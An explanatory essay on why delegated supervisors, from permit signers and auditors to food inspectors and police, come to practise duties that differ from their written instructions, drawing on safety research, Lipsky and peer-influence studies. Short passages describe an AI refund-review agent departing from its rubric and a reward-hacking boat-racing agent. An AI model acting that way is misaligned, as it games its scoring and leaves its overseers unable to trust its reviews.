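# How Delegated Supervisors Come to Practise Duties That Differ from Their Written Instructions

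## What delegated supervisors are and how written and practised duties differ

A delegated supervisor is a person or system that checks or directs others' work on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation that delegates the supervision and issues the instructions. Foremen, food inspectors, auditors and bank examiners are delegated supervisors, and so are some AI systems. The supervised are the people, firms or AI agents whose work the supervisor checks. Principals usually write their instructions down, but what supervisors do from day to day often differs from them.

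This observation is old and applies to work in general. Steven Shorrock, a human-factors specialist quoted in Hodges' Model's *Fallacies of Work as Imagined* (2019), traces it to French ergonomists of the 1950s, who distinguished prescribed work (*le travail prescrit*) from the work people carry out (*le travail réalisé*) and held that an analyst has to consider both. More recent writers speak of "work-as-imagined" and "work-as-done". In *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, Hollnagel and Clay-Williams use these terms to compare what people are expected to do with what they do, without insisting that either is right. The same neutrality is useful when studying supervisors, because a departure from their instructions may be negligent, harmless or an improvement.

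### The permit example

Suppose a chemical company brings in contractors to weld pipework at its plant. Before they start, a site supervisor has to sign a permit to work. *Why are permit to work systems important?*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes the permit as a formal document setting out the job, its timing and the parts of the plant that are safe to work on, with a responsible person checking safety at each stage. The company's form lists five checks. The supervisor must walk to the job site before signing, confirm that the pipework is locked off, read the gas-test result, confirm that the crew has a fire extinguisher, and go back to inspect the site before closing the permit.

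The supervisor regularly makes three of the five checks without leaving the control room. She looks at the board where the lock keys hang, reads the gas test and asks the crew about the extinguisher. She does not make the two site visits, but she ticks all five boxes.

Her written duty is what the formal instructions require, which here is five checks. For other supervisors, the instructions may be in a job description, a policy or a prompt. Her practised duty is what she regularly does when the occasion for the duty arises, which here is three checks. A month without welding permits is therefore no evidence of her practice. A working norm is a shared, usually unwritten expectation about how the job is done, which newcomers learn and colleagues enforce. Three checks is the working norm if the other supervisors at the plant also make three, teach three to a new recruit and grumble at anyone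 who keeps a crew waiting for a site visit. A supervisor can have a practised duty without a working norm, because her colleagues may not share her habits.

The invented example has a close parallel on Piper Alpha, the North Sea oil platform where explosions and fire killed 167 people in 1988. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2013), operations representatives there often did not inspect the job site before suspending a permit at the end of a shift or closing it when the work was complete. Permits commonly lacked signatures and gas-test results. Craft supervisors often left permits on the control room desk instead of returning them in person, as the procedure required. According to AIChE's *Piper Alpha case history*, the permits for a spare pump and for its relief valve did not refer to each other. When the running pump failed, the control room staff knew only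 about the pump permit and had the spare returned to service.

### Four things that look alike

Someone who sees the supervisor sign one permit from her desk cannot tell from that alone whether she is using discretion the form allows, disobeying the form on this one occasion, or showing a lasting difference between her written and practised duty. Such a difference could have existed from the start or developed over time.

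Permitted discretion is a choice that the instructions leave to the supervisor. If the form asked for a site visit only "where the work is near live pipework", she could stay at her desk for a job in an empty yard and still be following it. The test is whether a fair reader would conclude that the instruction allows her choice. The form the company wrote has an unqualified box for each visit, so a fair reader would conclude that it doesn't allow her to stay at her desk. Many real instructions are vaguer, and the test may not settle those cases.

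A supervisor's later conduct shows whether a disobedient act was a single breach or part of her practised duty. If she skips the site visit one Friday because the crew wants to go home, but makes it for the next twenty permits, her practised duty is still five checks and she broke the rule once. Safety regulators draw a similar distinction. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, from the Irish Health and Safety Authority (HSA), separates routine non-compliance, where breaking a rule has become a normal way of working, from situational non-compliance under job pressures and exceptional non-compliance in emergencies. *Human factors*, from Australia's offshore safety regulator, NOPSEMA, adds that most members of the workplace commit a routine violation, which brings it close to a working norm. Situational non-compliance can also be regular. A supervisor who skips the site visit every time it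 rains has a practice of visiting only in dry weather, and should count as having a gap between her written and practised duties.

Motive plays no part in the test. HSE distinguishes errors, which people do not intend, from violations, which are deliberate but usually well-meaning, and warns that observers often see mistakes caused by poor training as violations. A supervisor whose trainer never mentioned the site visits and one who knows about them but can't be bothered both have a practised duty of three checks. Why each skips the visits may matter a good deal for blame and for how the company should respond.

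A standing gap is a difference between written and practised duty that exists from the start. Someone can test for one by comparing the form with what the supervisor did in her first weeks under it. If the form lists five checks, and she made three then and makes three now, the gap is standing. Drift is a change over time in the practised duty while the written duty stays the same. For example, a supervisor might make five checks in January, four by April and three by autumn, while the form lists five throughout. Testing for drift means observing the supervisor on at least two dates and checking whether anyone revised the form in between.

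The best-known account of drift is Snook's *Friendly Fire*, a study of how two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people on board. Snook defines practical drift as the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". The sociologist Diane Vaughan's term normalization of deviance describes a related process, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard.

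An observer who arrives late can easily confuse a standing gap with drift. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, points out that after an organisation introduces new work, practice can take a considerable time to stabilise, and is then likely to settle at some distance from the written rules. A gap that has looked constant for years may therefore be the result of earlier drift. The classification can also depend on whose practice is being described. Suppose the supervisor retires, and her successor learns three checks from her in his first week. He has had a standing gap from the start, although the practice attached to the post has drifted. If the company had instead begun with a three-check form and added the two visits later, a gap would have opened without the supervisor changing anything, and it would be best treated as a standing gap dating from the revision.

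### How researchers detect a gap

The most direct method is to watch, as Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) did in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, using video and sound recordings of 45 operations in one Danish operating theatre. The checklist there has 28 items, which staff are meant to say aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves. A nurse ticks the items off in the patient's electronic record. On the recordings, teams completed 47% of the items on average, compared with 89% according to the records. Team members introduced themselves in three operations on video, but in 43 according to the records.

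The 42-point difference overstates how much checking the teams left out, because the researchers counted an item only if somebody spoke it at the right time. Staff did check the anaesthesia machine and the pulse oximeter (the clip that measures blood oxygen), but silently. They counted sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but often too early to qualify, more than ten minutes before the wound was finally closed. These checks still departed from the written duty, which requires spoken confirmation at set moments, but a silent check is much less worrying than a missing one. The records also understated some of the checking. Teams verified the patient's identity in all 45 operations, but nurses ticked that item in only 39.

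People may behave better when they know someone is watching. Møller and colleagues thought this effect was probably small in their theatre, because the recorder had been running for nearly a year. Researchers without a recorder can send observers. Hospitals in Colorado had reported the surgical safety checklist as standard practice, but a survey had suggested that its use was inconsistent. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) then collected 854 direct observations from ten hospitals for *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*.

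When nobody can watch the supervisor at work, a second person can inspect the same case. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, used this method in the Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors measure the emissions of industrial plants and report them to the state regulator. The researchers sent independent technical agencies, unannounced, to measure the same pollutants at the same plants. Among plants under the ordinary audit system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. For particulate matter, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when 59% were. Day-to-day variation in emissions could explain a mismatch at one plant, but it ought to produce errors in both directions, and the auditors' readings clustered just under the limit.

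Two supervisors can also visit together. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho 2017) reports a randomised trial in the health department for Seattle and King County, in which pairs of food inspectors toured the same premises and scored violations separately. They disagreed in 60% of inspections; according to Elias and Ho, this means they cited major code items differently, even when they agreed about the food risks.

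Disagreement of this sort shows that practised duties vary between inspectors, but not which inspector has departed from the code, or whether either has. The model food code runs to nearly 800 pages, and Ho describes two Seattle inspectors who saw the same Caesar dressing made with raw egg and could not agree on whether it was a violation. Some of this disagreement surely reflects permitted discretion, but some probably doesn't, because after inspectors had compared and discussed their scores, they detected 17% to 19% more violations, and the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite any.

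A cheaper approach is to compare the supervisor's records with other evidence of the work. At the chemical plant, a manager could check the ticked boxes against the gate log, which would show that the supervisor never left the control room building. In Gujarat, the evidence was the price of an audit report. Auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), less than the researchers estimated it cost to visit most plants three times and have the samples analysed. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were frequently not taking complete measurements. Sometimes a pattern within the records is enough. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* describes a Harvard Business School analysis of thousands of food inspections, in which inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with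 each further inspection in their day. Unless the restaurants visited later happen to be cleaner, the decline must come from how the inspectors work.

Comparing records with outcomes is less reliable when the outcome is an accident. Inquiries after a disaster nearly always find departures from procedure, but Dekker argues that just as many departures may precede safe outcomes, so a researcher who studies only accidents learns little about what the departures contributed. Emissions are a better outcome to compare with records because they can be measured at any plant on any day.

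### Why documents and self-reports miss it

In most of these cases the person who performs the duty also writes the record of it, and that person and the record's readers may disagree about what it means. Dekker gives an example from aircraft maintenance. Supervisors take a mechanic's sign-off to mean that the mechanic followed the applicable procedures, so a manager who reads only the signatures will see full compliance. But mechanics, who may be short of parts, tools or time before the next flight, take it to mean that they got the job done despite these shortages.

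Interviews can show that practised duties differ from written ones, but they reveal little about how much. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists and learned that staff often documented the checklist as complete when it was not. Shorrock (2020), in *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed*, lists reasons why what people say about work differs from the work itself, including lack of knowledge, the difficulty of explaining technical detail and fear of the consequences.

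Principals do not always ask, either. Dekker argues that as long as nothing goes wrong, superiors have no reason to question their belief that people are following the procedures. The public inquiry into Piper Alpha criticised the platform's operator for taking the absence of feedback about problems with the permit system as a sign that all was well (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990).

### AI oversight agents

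An AI oversight agent is an AI system that reviews, approves, grades or blocks the work of people or other AI systems. For example, an online shop might let a chatbot answer complaints, but have a second AI system read any reply offering a refund before it goes out. The second system either passes the reply or holds it for a member of staff. The shop is the principal, the chatbot is the supervised, and the second system is the delegated supervisor. Its written duty is a rubric, the criteria the principal tells it to apply, which might be to hold any refund over £50 and any refund without an order number. Its behaviour also depends on how its developers trained it. If it regularly passes refunds without an order number when the customer sounds upset, its practised duty differs from the rubric. The shop can discover this much as the chemical company would, by having someone check a sample of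 the replies it passed.

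## Why written instructions leave part of the job undecided

Some of the difference between written and practised duties starts with the instructions themselves. They omit cases that nobody foresaw, use words that people read in different ways, contradict each other, or require more work than there is time for. The supervisor then has to settle something that the principal left open. If she regularly settles it the same way, her choice becomes part of her practised duty.

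### Where instructions run out

Suppose two crews arrive at the chemical plant to weld at opposite ends of the same pipe, but the permit form assumes one crew per job. The supervisor has to decide for herself whether to sign one permit or two. A longer form could cover this case, but not every case that will come up. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky doubts that longer instructions could ever cover work of this kind. He argues that police officers cannot carry instructions for every encounter, and that the public also wants officials to respond to each person's circumstances.

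Vague words leave a choice open even in cases the writer foresaw. Lipsky's example is the prison guard who reports an inmate for "silent insolence", which may amount to a dirty look. Two guards can apply this rule quite differently, and a fair reader might accept both versions, in which case both are using permitted discretion. The same look will still get an inmate into trouble on one shift and not on the next.

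When rules conflict, the supervisor cannot avoid departing from her instructions. Suppose one rule requires the permit supervisor to visit every job site before signing, and another forbids her to leave the control room unattended. When she is alone on a night shift, she has to break one. Writing more rules can make this worse. Lipsky describes welfare departments whose regulations were encyclopaedic and constantly changing, and argues that staff could not be expected to follow more than the basic ones.

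Written instructions also leave part of the job undecided when they require more work than there is time to do. According to Lipsky, US federal civil-rights compliance officers had so many required tasks and so few resources that they were free to set their own priorities. Lawyers in legal aid offices might be responsible for 80 to 100 clients while actively working on only a dozen or so cases.

In an invented case, an inspector has a list of 40 checks that take 6 minutes each. The list takes 240 minutes, but her shift leaves 150 for checking, so she can complete 25 checks and has to drop 15. The principal has in effect fixed the number of dropped checks by setting the list and the shift. The instructions don't specify which 15 to drop, and what she regularly does about this becomes her practised duty.

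A supervisor who has time to do only 25 of her 40 daily checks properly might start at the top of the list each day and stop when time runs out, so that nobody ever makes the last 15. She might drop the ones furthest from her office. Or she might begin each shift where she stopped the day before, so that she never misses the same check two shifts running. A fault that lasts for weeks could go unnoticed indefinitely under the first routine, while the rotating routine would give her a chance to catch it by the second shift. She could also rush through all 40 at 3.75 minutes each, which would fill in every box but might leave none of the checks worth much.

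All of these routines depart from the written duty, but they leave the principal with very different risks. The principal could close this standing gap by allowing another 90 minutes or cutting the list to 25 checks. Failing that, the principal could rank the checks and so decide which ones take priority.

### How coping routines become policy

Lipsky's book is about street-level bureaucrats, his term for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over how to treat them. They include teachers, social workers, police officers, prison guards and compliance officers. The last three are closer to delegated supervisors because they check other people's conduct on the state's behalf.

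Lipsky begins with these officials' shortage of time and information. They have more cases than they can handle as their instructions require and have to decide quickly, so they adopt shortcuts, such as sorting people into types or treating some cases as inactive. Citizens deal with officials who use these shortcuts, not with the statute or the agency's manual. If social workers lack the time for required home visits, the policy those families experience is that nobody visits. Lipsky concludes that officials' decisions, routines and coping devices "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

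He is sceptical that more staff would solve the problem. A new social worker takes over some of her colleagues' inactive cases, but each colleague can still actively work on only as many cases as before. Demand may also grow with the service. When Boston opened neighbourhood offices for its city government, requests for services through complaints rose by a third. This part of the argument applies less well to a supervisor with a fixed list. The inspector would still have 40 checks if she had more time, so an extra 90 minutes would help her.

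The book offers a theory supported by examples, and does not estimate how often routines displace written policy. Lipsky expects readers to find exceptions, and says the analysis is less likely to hold where officials have enough resources. But some of his examples are fairly convincing. Hospitals run by the US Veterans Administration could not treat outpatients, except for people who needed tests or other care before an expected admission. Doctors put many patients in this "pre-bedcare" category, and very few were admitted. After the administration began to allow outpatient treatment, one hospital took 148 patients into the new programme in the first five months. Its pre-bedcare list fell from 122 to 73 over the same period, and 51 patients moved directly from the list to the programme. Lipsky infers that the doctors had been using the exception to treat people who needed care but not a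 hospital bed.

### Officials with their own preferences

The hospital doctors were short of time, but they also disagreed with the rule. Political scientists have a separate account of such cases. They use the term bureaucratic drift for the difference between what legislators intended and what the agency does in carrying out the law. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast developed the theory in 1987. It treats legislators as principals who delegate to officials with their own preferences, and is concerned with how far the legislators can keep control. Despite its name, bureaucratic drift can be a constant gap rather than a growing one, because officials who dislike a law can depart from it on the day it takes effect.

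The two accounts suggest different remedies. More time should shrink a gap caused by overload, but it may not change one caused by officials' preferences. In that case, the principal needs closer oversight or different officials.

The causes can be hard to separate. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule meant to racially integrate its housing projects. Staff were to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the most vacancies, and anyone who refused all three went to the bottom of the waiting list. According to Lipsky, many employees wanted to keep favouring the elderly, poor white tenants who lived in the better projects. They stretched the rule's exceptions and told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Files often went missing, so an employee could help someone just by finding theirs. Some project managers did not report vacancies. Staff also received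 so many applications that proper controls were not feasible, which left them free to act on their preferences.

The same could happen with the inspector's 40 checks. Her workload forces her to skip 15, but she may choose the ones that involve climbing ladders or arguing with a difficult foreman.

Legislators can look for bureaucratic drift themselves, through reports and investigations, or wait for citizens and interest groups to complain. Relying on complaints takes less effort, but it works badly when the people affected cannot see what happened. An applicant in Boston, for example, had no obvious way of knowing that a clerk had found somebody else's file first.

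### Incomplete contracts and instructions to AI

Economists approach the same problem through contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do, and what they receive for it, in every possible situation, but real contracts are incomplete. Under an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, the buyer probably doesn't have to pay for rotten peas, and the farmer probably doesn't have to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, even though the agreement mentions neither case.

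*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reviews why people leave gaps in contracts. The parties cannot think of everything, and drafting costs time and money. They may leave out a condition because no court could verify whether it had occurred. Some gaps are deliberate, because the parties may expect to renegotiate when they know more or prefer to let a court fill in the missing term later.

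Somebody still has to decide what to do in situations the contract doesn't cover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on an economic distinction between formal authority, the right to make a decision, and real authority, the ability to carry out one's choice. The chemical company has formal authority over how its supervisor handles permits, but she has most of the real authority on a night when nobody else is watching.

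Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of AI systems face the same difficulty. In reinforcement learning, a designer gives the system a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does, and training steers it towards behaviour that scores well. The designer cannot anticipate every situation, so the rule will be wrong in some of them. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such errors routine and largely unavoidable, and argue that designers should plan for them as people who draft contracts do.

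Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns its reward by moving boxes across a room. The room is empty during training, but later someone puts a vase in the robot's path. The reward function has no term for vases, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around it. Law, custom and the prospect of being blamed or sacked would lead her to read the contract as including an implied term against breaking things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some way to consult similar outside norms. A fixed rule to protect vases would not be enough, because nobody would care about the vase if the boxes contained medical equipment that trauma patients urgently needed.

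They also warn against rewarding only what is easy to measure. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair may encourage them to recommend repairs that customers don't need. Similarly, a principal who scores an AI oversight agent on how many cases it clears may get less careful reviews.

The paper is a theoretical argument with illustrations and reports no experiments. Its robot also differs from an AI oversight agent that works from a rubric in ordinary language. A system trained on a great deal of human writing may well infer that it should not break a vase. But given only the instruction to hold "suspicious" refunds, it would still have to decide which refunds count as suspicious.

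### Whether every gap is a failure

A supervisor can depart from written instructions without failing at the job. The usual example is the work-to-rule protest, in which employees put pressure on their employer by following the rules exactly. James C. Scott, in a passage reproduced in Econlib's *KevinDC on Jakarta Local Knowledge Rules and Marines*, describes Paris taxi drivers who brought traffic to a standstill by obeying the whole traffic code. If full compliance stops the work, the principal has been relying on people to depart from the rules.

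A recent protest in South Korea suggests a weaker version of this claim. On 26 November 2026, railway workers at the state operator, Korail, began following safety and operating rules strictly. By 5 p.m., Korail had cancelled four services and 235 Seoul subway trains were at least 20 minutes late (The Korea Times, *Unionized rail workers launch work-to-rule campaign, 4 train services canceled*, 2026). The number of late trains rose to 445 on the second day and fell to 105 on the third, a Saturday (SBS News, *철도노조 준법투쟁 첫 주말…수도권 전철 105대 지연*). On 4 December, 206 of 1,664 metropolitan trains, about one in eight, were late by 5 p.m. (Segye Ilbo, *지도 앱에서도 뜨는 ‘열차 지연’…장기 파업 현실화할까*). The protest slowed the railway considerably, but most trains ran without such delays.

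Even these delays did not all come from following the rules. The workers also refused overtime, and ABC Color's *El sindicato ferroviario surcoreano inicia una huelga de celo* (2026) describes trains running below the speed limit, which a speed limit does not require them to do. Segye Ilbo reports that during a similar protest in 2009, the union said it was complying with the rules, while Korail called the protest a go-slow.

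French customs officers, who are closer to delegated supervisors, held a comparable protest in March 2019. Eurostar passengers in Paris reported delays of up to six hours, according to The Connexion's *Ports and Eurostar French customs protest will continue*. But Mediapart's *French customs officers' 'no-deal Brexit' work-to-rule continues* describes the officers' checks as "longer and more rigorous" than usual, and a union official told The Local that they were "reinforcing controls" as well as strictly applying the rules.

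Protesters can also read a vague rule unusually strictly. In 1938, French law required train drivers to consult their crew if there was any doubt about a bridge's safety. *Bosses Hate This One Trick*, in the labour magazine *In These Times*, reports that railway workers who could not legally strike responded by scrutinising every bridge, though the rule was presumably meant to apply to fewer of them.

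Work-to-rule protests are therefore decent evidence that organisations depend on some departures from their rules, but they don't show that those departures are safe. The Korean union itself said that trains had run on time only because staff worked endless overtime and worked alone in dangerous conditions. It attributed the delays to a shortage of workers.

The case for a departure is stronger when following the rule would defeat the principal's own purpose. The Veterans Administration wanted to provide hospital services to veterans, and admitting patients who didn't need a bed would have kept out others who did. Its later decision to allow outpatient treatment suggests that the doctors had a point. But a departure can help an organisation function without being good. Lipsky observes that work routines may contradict an agency's policy and still be necessary to its survival. One of his examples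 is police brutality, which policy forbids, but superiors may think they have to overlook some of it if officers are to risk assault.

A useful adaptation and a dangerous omission can also look identical until something goes wrong. Before the protest, Korean trains sometimes left a station although part of the platform screen door had not closed properly, and staff in effect tolerated this. During the protest, staff checked the doors several times and went to look at them before departure, according to *철도노조 준법투쟁, 왜 하는지 알려 줄게*, an OhmyNews opinion piece that relies on a labour newspaper. One reader complained that staff were closing the doors two or three times on purpose. Leaving on time was sensible if the usual problem was a faulty sensor and dangerous if a passenger's bag could have been caught in the door, but on an ordinary day passengers would see the same punctual train either way.

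A long safe record can be weak evidence that a shortcut is harmless. Suppose that skipping the site visit causes an accident once in every 10,000 permits, and the chemical plant issues 500 permits a year. The chance of ten years without an accident from this cause is about 61%. If skipping the visit were harmless, the chance would be 100%, which is only about 1.6 times as high.

To judge whether another check can replace a step, it helps to ask what hazard the step guards against and whether anything else covers that hazard. When the permit supervisor looks at the board in the control room where the lock keys hang, she gets some evidence that the pipework is locked off, and the company might reasonably accept this in place of a walk to the valves. But she cannot tell from there whether the crew has left cardboard under the weld.

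## How supervisors learn working norms from colleagues and predecessors

Most new supervisors learn from the people already doing the job how to fill the gaps in their instructions. They pick up these practices within a few weeks and may never think of them as departures from the rules.

### From the form to the working norm

A new permit supervisor at the chemical plant starts with a form that lists five checks. On his first shift, he watches a colleague sign a permit without leaving the control room, skipping two of the checks. He can't conclude much from one permit, but after seeing four colleagues do the same, he can be fairly sure that supervisors at the plant make only three.

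He still doesn't know what the others would think if he made all five, so he asks someone. Jennifer Dannals, Dale Miller and Emily Reit doubted that a person in his position would ask the most senior person available or copy the boss, and they ran a series of studies. *Want to Learn How Things Really Work at Your New Job?* (Waikar, 2021) describes the studies for Stanford's business school. In one, employees of a mid-sized advertising firm named the people they would recommend for information about social norms. In another, participants imagined being high-ranking members of a laboratory and chose an adviser of higher or lower rank, believing that they would work with that person. A third group played new members of a marketing team and explained which colleagues they would trust for advice about the organisation's culture.

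People generally preferred to learn norms from lower-ranked peers, even when they ranked high themselves, mainly because they expected lower-ranked people to pay more attention to norms. They did not especially expect these peers to be more honest or more like themselves. Dannals suggests that senior people can get away with ignoring norms and so may not notice them.

"Lower-ranked" here means lower among people at roughly one's own level, so the new permit supervisor would ask the most junior of the other supervisors, not a welder or a cleaner. However, none of the three studies concerned supervisors, and two used imagined jobs. Dannals also points out that the studies show who people think understands the norms, and people may be wrong about this. A supervisor who joined last year could describe the three-check routine accurately without knowing why it exists.

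If the newcomer walks to the site anyway, the crew has to wait, and a colleague teases him about it. He learns that the others expect three checks and mind when somebody makes five. When he trains the next recruit a year later, he may describe the site visits as something on the form that nobody does, or he may not mention them. If his predecessors dropped the visits during a winter when the plant was short of staff, the recruit has no way of knowing that the reason no longer applies.

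Some newcomers hear before they start that practice differs from the written rules. CNA's *Field Training Programs in Law Enforcement* notes that American police trainees are commonly told to forget what they have learned. Frake and Harmon (2023), in *Intergenerational Transmission of Organizational Misconduct*, cite a 1977 study of a police academy where instructors often taught rules badly because they assumed the cadets would later break them. The cadets also knew that officers on the street did not always do what was taught in class.

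### Two factory studies

Supervisors may even teach newcomers how to break a rule that it is the supervisors' job to enforce. *Crime and Punishment in the Factory* (Bensman and Gerver, 1963) describes this in an American aircraft plant. Workers assembling wings had to pass bolts through a metal plate into nuts that another crew had already fixed behind it, and the holes and nuts did not always line up. Realigning them was slow, and it was quicker to use a tap, a hard steel screw that cuts a new thread in the nut so that the bolt will go in. But a rethreaded nut may grip less well, and the misalignment is hard to see once the bolt is in. The company could sack a worker merely for possessing a tap, yet at least half of the workers in a position to use one owned one.

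New workers learned about the tap from experienced colleagues and from foremen, who had to keep production up. They learned to try other methods first, to use the tap skilfully, and to keep it out of the inspectors' sight. The plant's own inspectors knew workers used it and tended to look away if they were discreet. Workers had to be more careful around the Air Force inspectors who were also in the plant.

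The foremen and inspectors were therefore enforcing the working norm rather than the written ban. They expected workers to tap competently and only when necessary, and a worker could get into trouble for tapping carelessly or too openly. Bensman and Gerver argue that breaking the written rule helped keep the factory running. They question the view, common among earlier sociologists, that deviance is a rejection of a social system's norms.

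This study covers only one plant, so it is weak evidence about how often supervisors elsewhere teach violations. It does show that a working norm can be quite demanding. Newcomers had to learn two sets of standards for fitting bolts, though an outsider who discovered the taps might conclude that the factory had no standards for this work.

In Britain, industrial relations researchers call unwritten workplace rules "custom and practice". Earlier writers mostly thought that workers created these rules while managers neglected to stop them. Armstrong and Goodman (1979), in *Managerial and supervisory custom and practice*, apply the term to managers and supervisors themselves, using a case study of a medium-sized English factory. They build on William Brown's argument that managers create much of the precedent on which custom rests.

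In Brown's account, a foreman who wants to keep the peace, or a senior manager who intervenes without knowing the rules, may reinterpret or break an existing rule. Workers and their representatives then cite this as a precedent. If managers then recognise the new practice, it gains some legitimacy and becomes fairly stable. Brown thought that shop stewards (the workers' elected representatives) mainly tried to preserve and tidy up customs that managers had started, rather than push for new ones at every opportunity.

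For example, a foreman might let a crew leave 20 minutes early one Friday after a hard week. The crew asks again the next Friday, and he finds it awkward to refuse. By the time he retires, leaving early on Fridays is a custom, and his successor has to choose between continuing it and starting the job with a quarrel. The successor learns this part of the job from his predecessor through the crew, who remember what the predecessor allowed, although the two foremen may never have met.

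Brown uses "custom and practice" only for customs that intrude on something managers had the right to decide or had settled in a negotiated agreement. On this definition, custom replaces formal rules and does not just cover matters they leave open. The Friday custom would count if the agreed finishing time was 5 p.m., but a habit of taking turns to make the tea would not. Whether such a custom can change anyone's legal duties is a separate question.

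Brown also expected customs to accumulate through managers' mistakes and omissions, and to do so faster where managers had little control over one another and the workforce was well organised. Most of the earlier research came from large plants with strong workplace organisation, so Armstrong and Goodman's smaller factory is a useful addition, though it too is only one case. The aircraft plant and the English theory also suggest different ways for a principal to intervene. Retraining the foremen might weaken the norm about taps, but it would affect the Friday custom less, because the crew would still expect to leave early.

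### A simple model of peer influence

A newcomer who knows both the written rule and what colleagues do may end up somewhere between them. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen developed a model of social influence that can represent this. In their model, each person repeatedly averages other people's opinions with his or her own initial opinion. A simplified version puts the written standard in place of the initial opinion and averages only once:

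x = a × (written standard) + (1 − a) × (peer average)

Here x is the standard the newcomer adopts, and a, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the weight she gives to the written rule. She follows the rule exactly if a is 1 and copies her colleagues if a is 0.

Suppose the instructions tell a quality inspector to reject any batch with more than 10 defects, but her colleagues on average accept up to 16. If she gives the written limit a weight of a = 0.25 and her colleagues' limit the remaining 0.75, her own limit is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 16 = 14.5, so she will accept a batch with 14 defects and reject one with 15. All these numbers are illustrative.

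In the model, staff turnover narrows the gap between written and practised limits. If all the old inspectors leave and a new group learns from people whose limit is 14.5, the same weights give the new group a limit of about 13.4 and the group after that a limit of about 12.5. The gap shrinks by a quarter each time because every newcomer gives the written rule some weight. On these assumptions, learning from colleagues can prolong a gap but cannot maintain it forever or make it grow.

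A lasting gap then needs another explanation. Newcomers might ignore the written rule completely, or the conditions that produced the gap might persist. Persistent conditions seem more likely in the aircraft plant, where parts kept arriving out of line and each generation of workers had its own reason to want a tap. An inspector with 40 checks to do and time for 25 is in a similar position. If such conditions sustain the gap, a principal who removes them might expect it to close slowly as people leave.

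The simple version also treats all colleagues as equally influential. Suppose the inspector has five colleagues. The one who trains her accepts up to 20 defects, and the other four accept up to 15. The average is still 16, but if she gives the trainer as much weight as the other four together, the peer term rises to 17.5 and her limit to about 15.6. Researchers can test whether trainers have this extra influence.

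### Evidence from police forces

Peer influence is hard to test just by comparing groups. If lenient inspectors tend to work together, they may have influenced each other. But they may also have been lenient already when they chose the same office or a manager put them together, or they may have adapted separately to the same difficult factory. To isolate influence, researchers need cases where people get new colleagues for reasons unrelated to how those people would have behaved anyway. The best studies of this kind use police records.

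Quispe-Torreblanca and Stewart (2019), in *Causal peer effects in police misconduct*, studied about 35,000 officers and staff of London's Metropolitan Police between 2011 and 2014, looking at what happened when officers switched groups. An officer who stays in a team while others come and go keeps much the same temperament and duties, but their colleagues' misconduct record changes. They used instrumental variables, a technique that uses only the changes in peers' misconduct that should be unrelated to the officer's own tendencies. They estimated that a 10% increase in peers' earlier misconduct raised an officer's later misconduct by 8%.

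This is a large effect. The invented inspector responds by about the same amount, since a 10% rise in her colleagues' limit would raise hers by about 8%, but this is a coincidence and doesn't support the choice of a = 0.25. Ojmarrh Mitchell, a criminologist who wrote a commentary on the London study, said in PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion* that the study had avoided many of the problems of earlier research and indicated a causal relationship. But police managers do not move officers at random, so the result depends on the instruments having dealt with this. The study also measures accusations of misconduct, which could rise because people scrutinise a team more closely after a known offender joins it.

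New police officers in Dallas had no say in who trained them. After the academy, a recruit there spends six months on patrol with field training officers, experienced officers who teach and evaluate recruits. The first trainer has the recruit for seven weeks, two others follow for seven weeks each, and the first returns for the final three. Adger, Ross and Sloan (2023), in *The Effect of Field Training Officers on Police Use of Force*, report that commanders matched recruits with trainers without regard to the recruits' characteristics or academy performance. To check this, they tested whether recruits' age, race, sex or hiring date predicted what sort of trainer they got. Only one of 35 comparisons was statistically significant, about what chance would produce.

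Adger and colleagues estimated how often each trainer had used force before meeting the recruit, compared with other officers on similar emergency calls. They then followed the recruits after training. Recruits whose trainer was one standard deviation more forceful were 16% to 17% more likely to use force on a call, or 12% more likely after adjusting for the kinds of calls they attended. The effect lasted about two and a half years. The increase was 14% to 18% in the later published version, according to Northeastern University's *Police recruits learn a lot from their field training officers*.

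These percentages can give the wrong impression of how closely recruits copy their trainers. One standard deviation is a big difference between trainers, equal to 138% of the average rate of force in the working paper. Force is also rare, used in about 12 of every 10,000 calls, so an increase of 14% to 18% adds about two calls per 10,000. In the published version, Adger and colleagues estimate that a recruit's rate of force rises by 0.11 to 0.14 for each one-unit increase in the trainer's rate. Read as the weight a recruit gives to a single trainer, this is far below the 0.75 that the invented inspector gives to her colleagues as a group.

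The first trainer nevertheless seems to matter much more than the others. When Adger and colleagues estimated the effects of all three together, the first had a clear effect, while the estimates for the second and third were close to zero. This fits the idea that newcomers are most open to influence at the start, but the first trainer also gets three extra weeks and conducts the final evaluation.

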